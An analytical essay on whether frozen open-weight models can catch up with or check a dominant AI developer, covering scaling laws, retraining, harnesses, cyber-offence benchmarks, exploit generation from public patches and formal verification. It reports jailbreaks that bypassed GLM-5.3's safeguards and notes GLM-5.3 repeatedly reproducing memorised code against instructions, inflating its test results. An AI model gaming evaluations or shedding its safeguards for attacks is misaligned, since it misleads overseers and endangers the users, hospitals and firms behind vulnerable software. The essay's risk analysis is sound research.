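Lambert, who helps to build open models, says that many users set one up once, if it performs well enough, and never replace it. In Mozilla's survey, developers complained more often about the cost of computing (27 per cent) and about maintenance and updates (24 per cent) than that open models were not good enough (17 per cent). However, these developers could mostly choose among recent models, and might be less satisfied with one that was three years old.

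If releases stopped, people could no longer switch to a better free model, so they would have to keep the old one or depend on the leader. Some would accept much worse performance to avoid that dependence, particularly if they had reason to fear the leader. People would therefore probably keep using the last open model for longer than current usage suggests, though we can't tell from usage whether it would still be good enough for their needs.

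## Whether holders of old weights can improve them or catch up

Holders of an old model can improve it by training it further, running it with better software, letting it work longer on each problem, or training it on a stronger model's answers while they can still get them. If it is good enough, they might also use it to do AI research. But all of this takes computing power, and the leader can do the same things with a better model and more chips.

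### Catching up on a fixed budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make the most hopeful argument for people with small budgets. They claim that cheaply trained models will eventually perform almost as well as the leader's, even if the leader keeps raising its spending. They start from a scaling law, a formula that relates the compute used in training to how well a model predicts text:

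L = E + A / C^α

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). C is the effective training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A sets how far above E the loss starts, and α sets how quickly the loss falls towards E as compute grows. The paper uses E = 1.7, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155. With these values, increasing compute tenfold removes only 30 per cent of the loss above E.

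In the paper's example, two developers each begin by spending 1,000 dollars on training, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Call this starting amount C₀. Every year, better chips provide 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. A developer who spends 1,000 dollars every year therefore gets 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also multiplies its spending by almost 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap in loss between them is:

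A / (3.9ᵗC₀)^α − A / (14ᵗC₀)^α

The leader's loss falls faster at first, so the gap opens. But the leader soon gets close to E and has little left to gain, while the developer on a fixed budget is still improving. The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. The timing of the peak depends heavily on α. If α is 0.057, a value from older scaling research, the peak comes after about ten years.

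### The same formula for a frozen copy

The developer on a fixed budget catches up by training a new model with each year's chips and algorithms. A frozen copy keeps the loss it had when its training ended, so its gap after t years is:

A / C₀^α − A / (14ᵗC₀)^α

As the leader improves, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the gap grows towards a limit of A / C₀^α (0.85 here) and never closes.

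| Years | Gap in loss on a fixed budget | Gap in loss for a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. After twenty years, the judge would need about 220 tokens to tell the fixed-budget model from the leader's, but only about three to tell the frozen copy from the leader's.

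The ceiling is lower if the last open model had more training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which models get special attention under EU regulation, the ceiling is 0.14 instead of 0.85. But it exists only because loss can't fall below E, so this is another case of the bounded measures that Fogelson and colleagues describe. The leader's model could keep getting better at things that loss doesn't capture, so even a good last release could end up far behind.

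### What loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens are easy to predict, so a small improvement in the average can hide a large change in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to get them right.

The formula also assumes that a model is trained to predict a fixed body of human writing. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to newer methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, or training on synthetic data, which models produce. These methods change what a model learns as well as how well it learns, and can take it beyond human ability. Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this is a serious limitation.

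Competitive games are another exception, because opponents look for situations the other side hasn't learned to handle. The paper accepts that a player with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead, although the gains may shrink as play becomes nearly perfect. Much of a struggle with a consolidator would be competitive in this way.

The paper's own data give mixed support. The gap between the best model and the best cheap one had narrowed by 2025 on a test of general knowledge. But the gap between the leader and models of a fixed size seemed to be constant or growing.

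*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers and four others, weakens the argument further. *Meek Models* assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally, but the later paper found that the most important ones help large training runs much more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the difference as a yearly gain of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. With those rates in the formula, the gap on a fixed budget peaks at 0.36 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.25 after ten years. Small developers would still catch up eventually, but much more slowly.

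### Further training

Holders of a copy can change it by training it further. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks that experts had built so that hidden tests could mark the model's work automatically. They trained only a small add-on to the model and went through the tasks once.

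After training, the model scored higher on all six tests. Its score rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent on DeepSWE, from 67.4 to 82.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 5.0 to 25.0 on SWE-Marathon. Most of its earlier failures on DeepSWE had been near misses, so the training may mainly have made it more reliable at work it could almost do. Surge AI, which produced the study, sells expert-written training data, so it benefits from results like these.

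A new release can still improve performance much more than retraining an old model. In Amazon's comparison, Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, far above the retrained K2.7 Code, although the two scores may come from different test set-ups.

On SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier test that uses real software bugs, further training made an old model better than its successor. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The retrained model scored 3.0 to 6.0 points higher than the unmodified Qwen3.6, which had scored only 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than the original Qwen3.5. But such gains can depend on the agent software. Another company's retrained version of Qwen3.6 improved by 3.4 points with the agent software its developers used, but got slightly worse with a different program.

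Some kinds of training produce smaller gains. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that an extra stage of training, which included records of AI agents at work, raised a large Nemotron model's DeepSWE score from 11.7 to 15.7. Each comparison was a single run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

A university department could afford to train a small model this way. Each experiment in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model and took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or about one to two days on a machine with eight GPUs.

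Further training works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can with code. A pensions office might also have thousands of old cases with known outcomes to train on. If its old model made slightly too many mistakes to run the service, training could make it accurate enough without bringing it any closer to the leading model overall. Companies already put extra effort into their weak points. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve more in categories where they trail competitors. Holders of old weights could be even more selective about what they improve, because they only need the model to do their own work.

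### Better software around the model

A model that carries out tasks needs software, called a harness, to give it instructions, tools and a record of what it has done. Changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published scores on software problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent with one harness and 38.8 per cent with another. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude Opus 4 in a single harness raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment on general assistant tasks in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points.

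These are differences between bad and good software, so people who already have good software can't expect gains that large. The differences also seem smaller for stronger models. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, published scores ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

AI can also improve a harness automatically. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 studied records of an agent's work and rewrote its harness. With the new harness, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 30.0 to 35.6 per cent on GAIA2, a test of assistant tasks. *CoTrace* (2026) cites research in which better harnesses gave small models a large fraction of frontier performance without changing their weights.

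*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) recommends using a good frontier model to propose changes to the harness, because the quality of the model's diagnosis limits how much the harness improves. Outsiders would therefore do best to tune their harnesses before they lose access to the leader's models, and they could keep using the tuned harnesses afterwards.

Improving the software around a model, called a harness, may not make the model more capable of hard work. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares better harnesses with larger models and with more computing per problem. A better harness sometimes did better when each system had one attempt, but worse when each had many. Average gains also hid poor results on hard tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that automatically improving a harness doesn't reliably beat using the same budget for repeated attempts. Much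 of the benefit may come from making a model succeed more consistently at tasks it could already do sometimes.

### More computing power per problem

Holders of an old model can also improve its results by running it many times on the same problem or letting it reason for longer. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that using extra inference compute to search for solutions raised the score of an open model with 30 billion parameters from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

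How much a model gains from repeated attempts depends on how good it already is. If it solves a certain problem 10 per cent of the time, twenty independent attempts give it an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one right, but if it can never solve the problem, extra attempts don't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that extra compute helps models of middling skill most, while weak models repeat their failures and strong ones have little left to gain. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that must pass a set of tests but difficult when it is a plan to win an election.

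*Meek Models* uses a simple theory in which a model with half the training compute performs equally well if it gets twice the inference compute. If this held without limit, running a frozen copy with a hundred times as much inference compute would cut the ceiling on its gap from 0.85 to 0.42. Holders with a fixed budget would need almost 14 years to afford that if chips improved 1.4-fold a year.

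The leader can also spend more on inference, and may gain more from each dollar. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to evidence that differences between frontier models often become clearer at high levels of compute, and warns that fixed-budget tests can miss how well newer models use additional compute. An old model that looks close to the leader's on quick tasks might therefore be much further behind when both can work for days.

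### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can help more than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek tested both on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model when it released R1 in January 2025. The model scored 47 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems after reinforcement learning and about 73 per cent after training on R1's answers.

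But distillation needs a teacher model, and if open releases stopped and the leader cut off access, outsiders would have only the answers they had already collected and the other old models they had downloaded. They could train smaller models on the best old model's answers, which would make its abilities cheaper to use, but the smaller models would be unlikely to surpass it. A consolidator would have an obvious reason to cut outsiders off early, and Anthropic's new defences show that companies already try to limit distillation while still selling access.

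### How much time these improvements buy

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, 2023) introduced a measure for comparing such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the extra training compute that would raise a model's score by as much as the improvement does. The 2023 paper found that most of the techniques it examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

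In *Meek Models*, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that pace, a fivefold gain equals about seven months of the leader's progress, and a twentyfold gain equals about fourteen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. That would equal about ten months of the leader's progress.

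Holders of old weights could combine several of these techniques, but the gains might not multiply. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues combined several training improvements, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The leader will also have already applied most known techniques to its own models, so applying them to an old model later only narrows the existing gap. The techniques can delay the point at which an old model becomes useless for a contest by perhaps a year or two, but they don't stop the gap from growing again afterwards.

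### Using an old model to do AI research

To keep up for longer, outsiders would have to make their own discoveries. Open models can already do some of this work. Kimi K3 optimised kernels for its own developers and built a compiler, which translates code into instructions for chips. Moonshot AI reports that the compiler matched or beat two widely used tools on the tests it supported and worked well enough to train a small language model. Moonshot also tested K3 and several closed models on four kernel problems for up to 24 hours each. K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

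This sort of work is easy to check, but the gains can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that is already 50 per cent efficient, which can be improved at most twofold. They warn that if AI improves only some parts of the process, progress may speed up for a while and then stall because of the parts it doesn't improve.

A bigger obstacle is that testing ideas takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Holders of an old model could use it to come up with thousands of experiments a day, but they could run only as many as they had chips for.

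Small experiments can also miss the best ideas. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his colleagues tested techniques on a model with about 165 million parameters. Those that help at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient in total. Published results suggest that techniques that need a lot of compute bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but in the tests some of these did nothing for the small model or made it worse. Josephson thinks such techniques account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain.

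*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, that a shortage of compute makes it harder both to discover advances that depend on scale and to benefit from them. Its experiments compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low standard, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Two advances that work better at larger scales, including the switch to transformers, explain 88 per cent of the efficiency gains the paper could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

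Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing, as Josephson reports, that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithms have kept improving even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what leading companies now consider a small experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, more than most outsiders have. Both sets of experiments used very small models and left out reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. Outsiders might find more to discover in that later training, because they can start from finished weights.

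DeepSeek is the best example of what a developer can do with fewer chips. Its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and didn't outperform it. But DeepSeek had far more computing power than most holders of open weights, and Sanderson and colleagues quote its chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Josephson adds that the most important techniques in V3 work best at large scale.

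Even leading companies don't seem able to keep progress accelerating through AI research alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent, though it has been rising. Outsiders with an old model might make useful discoveries, but they would be very unlikely to start an acceleration that the leader hadn't already achieved with better AI and more compute.

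### What the hardware costs

Researchers using an old model also need chips to run it. For Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists either eight of Nvidia's largest chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older Nvidia H100s, which it rents out for a total of 64 dollars an hour, or about 560,000 dollars for a full year. A ministry or a large newspaper could afford that, but most individuals could not. A cluster of sixteen small desktop AI machines, at a little over 100,000 dollars, may be the cheapest practical way for a small organisation to own the hardware.

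Running a given model will get cheaper, but more slowly than AI prices in general. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, but part of that comes from new, more efficient models, which holders of a frozen copy don't get. If they benefited only from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year, the bill for K3 would fall from 560,000 dollars to about 104,000 after five years. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, so the leader may be using AI in ways that outsiders couldn't afford even if they had the weights.

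Research would take much more computing power than running the model. A university with 64 advanced chips might use half of them to run four copies of K3 and the other half for experiments. The second half would provide about 280,000 GPU-hours a year. V3's training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, excluding earlier experiments, so the university would need ten years to supply that much. Newer chips are faster than the ones DeepSeek used, but a single large training run would still take the university years.

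Outsiders could pool their resources. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call weights on their own "inert" and argue that governments should pay for the computing, further training and staff that make them useful. They also point out that each group collects data from its own users, but nobody combines this data to improve the model. A shared public institution could provide these resources and combine the data. But like the firms that host open models, it would be an easy target for a consolidator.

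Governments could afford to go further than that. At the two dollars per GPU-hour that Hyperstack's price implies, V3's final training run would cost about 5.6 million dollars. If experiments took nine times as much computing as that run, the total would be around 56 million, plus staff and data. A medium-sized country could pay this several times over if it could get the chips. It could then train new models every year, which would put it in the position of the developer on a fixed budget, who eventually closes most of the gap in loss. The old weights would save it some time at the start, but it would rely on its own computing power to keep up.

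## What weaker models can do in cyber attack and defence

Cybersecurity is the easiest field in which to compare weaker and stronger models. Testers can give two models the same simulated network and budget, then check whether each one breaks in. Hacking is also the field where a consolidator could use a new model soonest.

### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

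The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

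Other testers get similar figures but disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. By these comparisons, it was four months behind in hacking and six months behind in general. Epoch AI's figures show a larger lag in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag in its title for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, while Epoch AI's general estimate in the spring was four months. A difference of two or three months between such estimates probably doesn't mean much.

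Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

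On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No publicly released model had done that before April, so if one success is enough, K3 was only a little over three months behind. The most reliable closed models, however, completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

An attacker who can try ten times may be able to tolerate nine failures, unless they alert the defenders. The test doesn't penalise setting off alarms, so it makes unreliable models look better than they are. Low prices also make repeated attempts easier. AISI estimates that a full-length run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would be little use if it got stuck at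 the same step each time.

### What one generation changed

A lag of a few months can be the difference between always failing and always succeeding. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about four months after Sol's release, and four months is the low end of AISI's estimate of the lag for open models.

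Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberately planted weak route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median times and costs of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At $168 per network, a consolidator with $1 million could attack almost 6,000 networks like this one.

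Most real networks differ from AISI's test network in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. The test network had automatic security controls, but no staff watched for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if they were intruders who already had a foothold but no passwords. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which suits this comparison because a consolidator would do the same. Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

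The security company Irregular also compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The first three rows of the table show success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the last shows AISI's result.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks in attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
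| Whole attack on Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

The two models are close on single tasks because Sol was already good at most of them. A whole attack strings many of these tasks together, so small differences in reliability add up. AISI also saw both Astra models treat the network as a research problem, form hypotheses about it and build their own tools, which was new in its tests. An open model that matches an older closed one on short tests could therefore still fail in a long attack.

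The third row gives defenders some hope. GPT-6 Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection, and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy's network, so alert staff might have caught the attack. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, although the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

### Attacks that need only an older model

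A model well behind the frontier can still do serious damage to people whose software is out of date. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, the fix can reveal the flaw in the version people are still using.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used public security fixes to produce a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about 1,000 dollars in computing and could have read files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page prepared by the attacker. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

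The price excludes more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on building a realistic test environment and on earlier trials. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second flaw that nobody had made public. Epoch AI reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after roughly another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

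In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, also turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. This result can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes while Epoch AI counted releases, which can contain many fixes, and the attacks had different goals.

A frozen copy could keep this ability for years, because every new fix provides fresh information. It doesn't have to discover the flaw itself, since someone with a better model may already have done that. Software companies can protect their users by keeping fixes private until an update is ready and by releasing updates sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow.

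This is a poor way to restrain a consolidator, though, because the consolidator can update its own machines before it publishes a fix, or never publish one. The victims would mostly be ordinary users, hospitals and small companies, and some of them might turn to the consolidator for protection. The Firefox results are therefore better evidence that old models endanger the public than that they restrain a consolidator.

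In October 2026, Nathan Lambert had to reconsider how dangerous capable open-weight models are. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 seemed to have reached a similar level, and he had seen little change more than a month after Zhipu published its weights. Then so many critical flaws were disclosed, including one in the software platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October".

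Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm. In the Firefox case, an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. He still thinks open models provide balance.

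Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic are more worried. In their 2026 paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but accept that it can help defenders too. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the model's developer, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

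Neither side can settle the matter by counting disclosed flaws, because somebody can now fix those flaws, and the people who found them may have used a closed model. But if Lambert is right that a model of this kind causes only turbulence among ordinary companies, then threatening a consolidator's computers with old models would do little to deter it, because it is better protected than those companies.

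### Finding flaws before an attacker does

Defenders need to know whether an old model can find the flaws in their software before attackers do. Several people tested this after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it was unusually good at hacking. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open models trailed Claude Opus on harder programs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as the less capable GLM-5, so the improvement came from better post-training, which is encouraging for anyone able to train old weights further. But Opus is weaker than Mythos Preview, so these results don't show that open models could find every flaw Mythos Preview can.

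Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws.

Tests like these can make a model look better than it would on unfamiliar software, because it may remember the code. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, though sometimes the memorised code only confirmed what the model had already found. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, which inflates their results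 too, so this doesn't prove that open models are further behind.

A study that asks an open model to rediscover a flaw first credited to a frontier model is less informative if the flaw is already public, because the open model may have read about it. The study is even less informative if the researchers show the open model only the faulty part of the program, because it then has to read only twenty lines of code when the frontier model may have had to search a million.

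False alarms also matter, because a model that called all code unsafe would flag every well-known flaw. Suppose a program has one faulty function among 10,000, and a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. The model's users would have to check about 100 false alarms to find the real flaw. A fair test would use flaws found after the model was trained, give the model the whole program and count its mistakes.

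OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. The model scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but some of the drop could be because the model was less familiar with them.

The code a frozen copy memorized in training will also become less useful each year. By 2030, programmers will have rewritten much of the software that a model trained in 2026 memorized. The model's holders could train it on newer code, but they would have to keep doing so.

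### Writing alarms for known attacks

Old models may do better at detecting intruders. Security teams collect records of activity on their computers and write rules that raise an alarm when the records match a known kind of attack. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks. In each task, the model read a report about an attack, searched the records for traces of it and wrote a detection rule.

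GLM-5.3-flash, an open model, scored highest, with 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cost 2 dollars to run on all 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and cost 50 dollars. Garg and colleagues regard the leading models as tied, because the differences are small and another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with just 27 billion parameters scored 0.68, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, which is about two months older than GLM-5.3, scored only slightly lower, at 0.66 compared with 0.70.

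Some weaker models mainly needed more time. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70 messages and scores an unfinished task as zero. With a higher limit, one small DeepSeek model's score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. Someone running an old model on a spare server could easily let it work longer.

All the models still missed a lot, and the best score for the accuracy of the search results was only 0.68 out of 1. Every task also started with a report on an attack that somebody had already noticed. If a consolidator used a new method, there would be no report until a victim discovered the intrusion and told others. An old model could then help everyone else write an alarm within hours, but it couldn't protect the first victim this way.

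### Flaws that only the leader can find

A leader with a better model can find flaws that nobody else can. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had comparable models.

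This worked because Anthropic chose to share. A consolidator could run the same search, fix its own systems and tell nobody else. If open releases stopped, the preparation time would no longer end after 4 to 7 months, because there would be no new open model capable of finding the same flaws.

Suppose the leader's model finds 80 usable flaws in a country's software, and an old model finds 40 of the same ones. If the country fixes those 40, criminals who have only the old model have no flaws left to use, but the leader still has 40. Half of the leader's attacks that need one flaw still work, but only about an eighth of those that need three separate flaws do, assuming the old model is equally likely to find any of the 80. The leader could then build new attacks from the remaining flaws. Fixing the flaws an old model finds would therefore delay a consolidator and make its work more expensive,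 but probably wouldn't keep it out.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, but that depends on their having tools about as good as the attacker's, which people with a frozen copy of a model would not have.

### Proofs that hold against any attacker

Formal verification avoids this problem because a correct proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those no model has found, and holds against any attacker as long as its assumptions are true. A programmer or an AI states a property mathematically, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and writes a proof that the property holds for every permitted input. A separate program called a proof checker then verifies each step.

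Until recently, formal verification took far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Claude first had to fix errors in some of the libraries.

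The proven properties are narrow. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software that a government or a hospital uses.

A frontier model did this work, so it isn't evidence that an old open model could. But anyone can keep the proofs. Outsiders who expected to lose access to the leader's models would benefit from having as much software as possible verified beforehand. They wouldn't have to trust the model that wrote the proofs, because the checker would reject any invalid step. They would still have to check that the proven property was the one they needed, since a hostile model could write a valid proof of a useless property. An old model that the leader couldn't alter might help them read the mathematical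 statement and look for gaps.

When programmers change a program, its old proof may no longer apply, and someone has to repair it. An old model is better suited to repairing proofs than to searching for flaws, because the proof checker catches every failed attempt. The model can keep trying without anyone having to read the failures. When a model searching for flaws misses one, its users get no sign of it.

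An old model would be unable to make some repairs, however often it tried. The owners could then keep using the last verified version, which would remain as secure as before in the ways the proof covers. But they would have to do without new features, and after a few years the program might not work with newer equipment. Alternatively, they could make only the changes their model could prove safe. A tax office might accept that limit for the program that guards its records, though probably not for everything on its staff's computers.

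A consolidator would look for ways around the proofs. A proof about a program usually assumes that the chip works as designed, so a flaw in the chip could let an attacker in. A proof that rules out memory errors doesn't protect against a stolen password or a new way of breaking the encryption. The leader's private discoveries would matter most in areas the proofs don't cover, and an old model might not help anyone else make those discoveries first.

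People also misconfigure verified programs. AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, yet a configuration mistake still gave the models extra access. An old model could check a network for common mistakes like this every night, leaving the leader fewer easy ways in. But the leader might not need a technical flaw if it could persuade or pay an employee to give it access.

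## What an old model is worth in trade, bargaining and persuasion

A dominant AI developer can gain power over people by selling them a service they come to depend on, without breaking into their computers. An old open-weight model limits what the developer can ask in return, because customers can use the old model instead.

Suppose the leader's model is worth 100 a year to a customer. An old copy is worth 70 and costs 5 to run, so it would leave the customer with 65. The leader can charge at most 35, because at any higher price the customer would do better with the old copy. If the leader's model improves until it is worth 300, the leader can charge 235, and the customer still keeps 65.

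The old copy therefore protects a fixed amount of value, so the customer's share falls from 65 per cent at first to 22 per cent later as the total grows. This is some comfort to people who fear ending up worse off than they are now, but much less to people who fear that the leader will collect most of the world's wealth, because all the new value goes to the leader.

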